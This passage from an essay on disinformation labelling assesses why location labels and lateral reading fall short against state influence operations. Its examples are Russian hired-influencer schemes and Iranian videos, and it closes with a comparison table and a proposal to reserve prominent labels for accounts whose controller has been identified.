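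Lateral reading also depends on someone else having already investigated the source. It would probably have caught some of the International Burke Institute's false claims, since UNICEF's site would not list the institute as a partner. But before OpenAI and Meta published their findings in August 2026, a search for who ran the institute would have turned up little to connect it to Russia, and an anonymous account with a cartoon avatar gives readers even less to look up.

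Checking where accounts are run from also takes time. Someone who sees 100 clips a day and spends one minute checking each would need an hour and forty minutes. Checking only the two she is about to share would take two minutes and protect her friends as well as herself. That seems to me the realistic use of the method, though she will still have watched the other 98 clips without checking them.

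### Hired locals and open foreigners

A location label would have worked well against the wartime radio stations. It would have placed the New British Broadcasting Station in Germany and the Prussian-sounding "Chief" in England, because each side had to bring native speakers of the enemy's language to its own country to use them. A government today can use such speakers without moving them.

In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two RT employees over a scheme that secretly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which published videos by well-known American commentators. The commentators said they hadn't known where the money came from. Their accents and opinions were real, and X would have correctly shown that their accounts were run from the United States.

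Storm-1516 uses a similar method. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill says that the operation invents a story and then has influencers spread it, as a marketing company would. He and his colleagues followed 11 such stories about the Ukrainian president, including one about his wife buying a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. On average, each story made up about 8% of all discussion of him on X in the week after it appeared. By then, many of the people repeating these stories were ordinary users who didn't know the stories were Russian. A location label on their accounts would show where those users live, not where the stories came from.

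Hiring people in a third country also confuses readers. Max Lesser and Leah Siskind note in *X's Location Feature Exposes a Real Problem, but Does Not Fix It* (The Cipher Brief, 2025) that Russia has outsourced work aimed at Americans to operators in Ghana and Nigeria. A reader who sees "Nigeria" will probably think of a scammer rather than Russia.

The panel reveals little about a publisher that is openly foreign. Explosive Media's Lego-style videos were openly Iranian from the start, so a panel showing Iran would have told followers of the original account what they already knew. It might have helped people who saw a copy, but when an American posts a copy, the panel shows the United States. Viewers lacked the information that the Iranian government was a customer.

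### What a useful label needs

The table compares the approaches on the features that decided how well they worked.

| | Seen with the post | Names who is in control | Hard to evade | Safe for honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State media label | Yes, but often too faint to notice | Yes | No, since an outlet can publish through fronts | Mostly |
| Alert on a covert account | Yes | Yes | Only if the platform identifies the operator | Yes, if the platform is right |
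| X's country display | No | No | No, because of proxies and hired locals | Exiles are at risk |
| Weibo's location tags | Yes | No | No, for the same reasons | Tags led to regional abuse |
| Lateral reading | Only if the reader searches | Sometimes | Depends on what others have published | Yes |

Naming who controls an account seems to matter more than naming the country. With chatbots, disclosing the purpose weakened the message, but a foreign label didn't. The Russian alerts on Twitter are consistent with this, since they exposed a government posing as an ordinary user. Labels work only if people see them, and the grey tags show how easily readers can fail to take in accurate information that a platform displays.

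Mistakes do more harm when the country is displayed more prominently. When X wrongly shows Japan on a profile that few people open, the account's owner can laugh it off. If the same error appeared in a blue box beside every post, all his readers would see it. On Weibo, even accurate tags drove people out of the conversation. I would therefore keep the country on the profile, where it helps investigators and curious readers, and reserve prominent labels for accounts whose controller has been identified by other means.

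There would be few of those, because investigators often can't name an operator, and a label applied after months of work comes too late for everyone who watched in the meantime. Hired locals would need a different rule, requiring them to disclose who pays them, wherever they live. The Tennessee case suggests the company would have to disclose this too, because a commentator may not know who is ultimately paying him.
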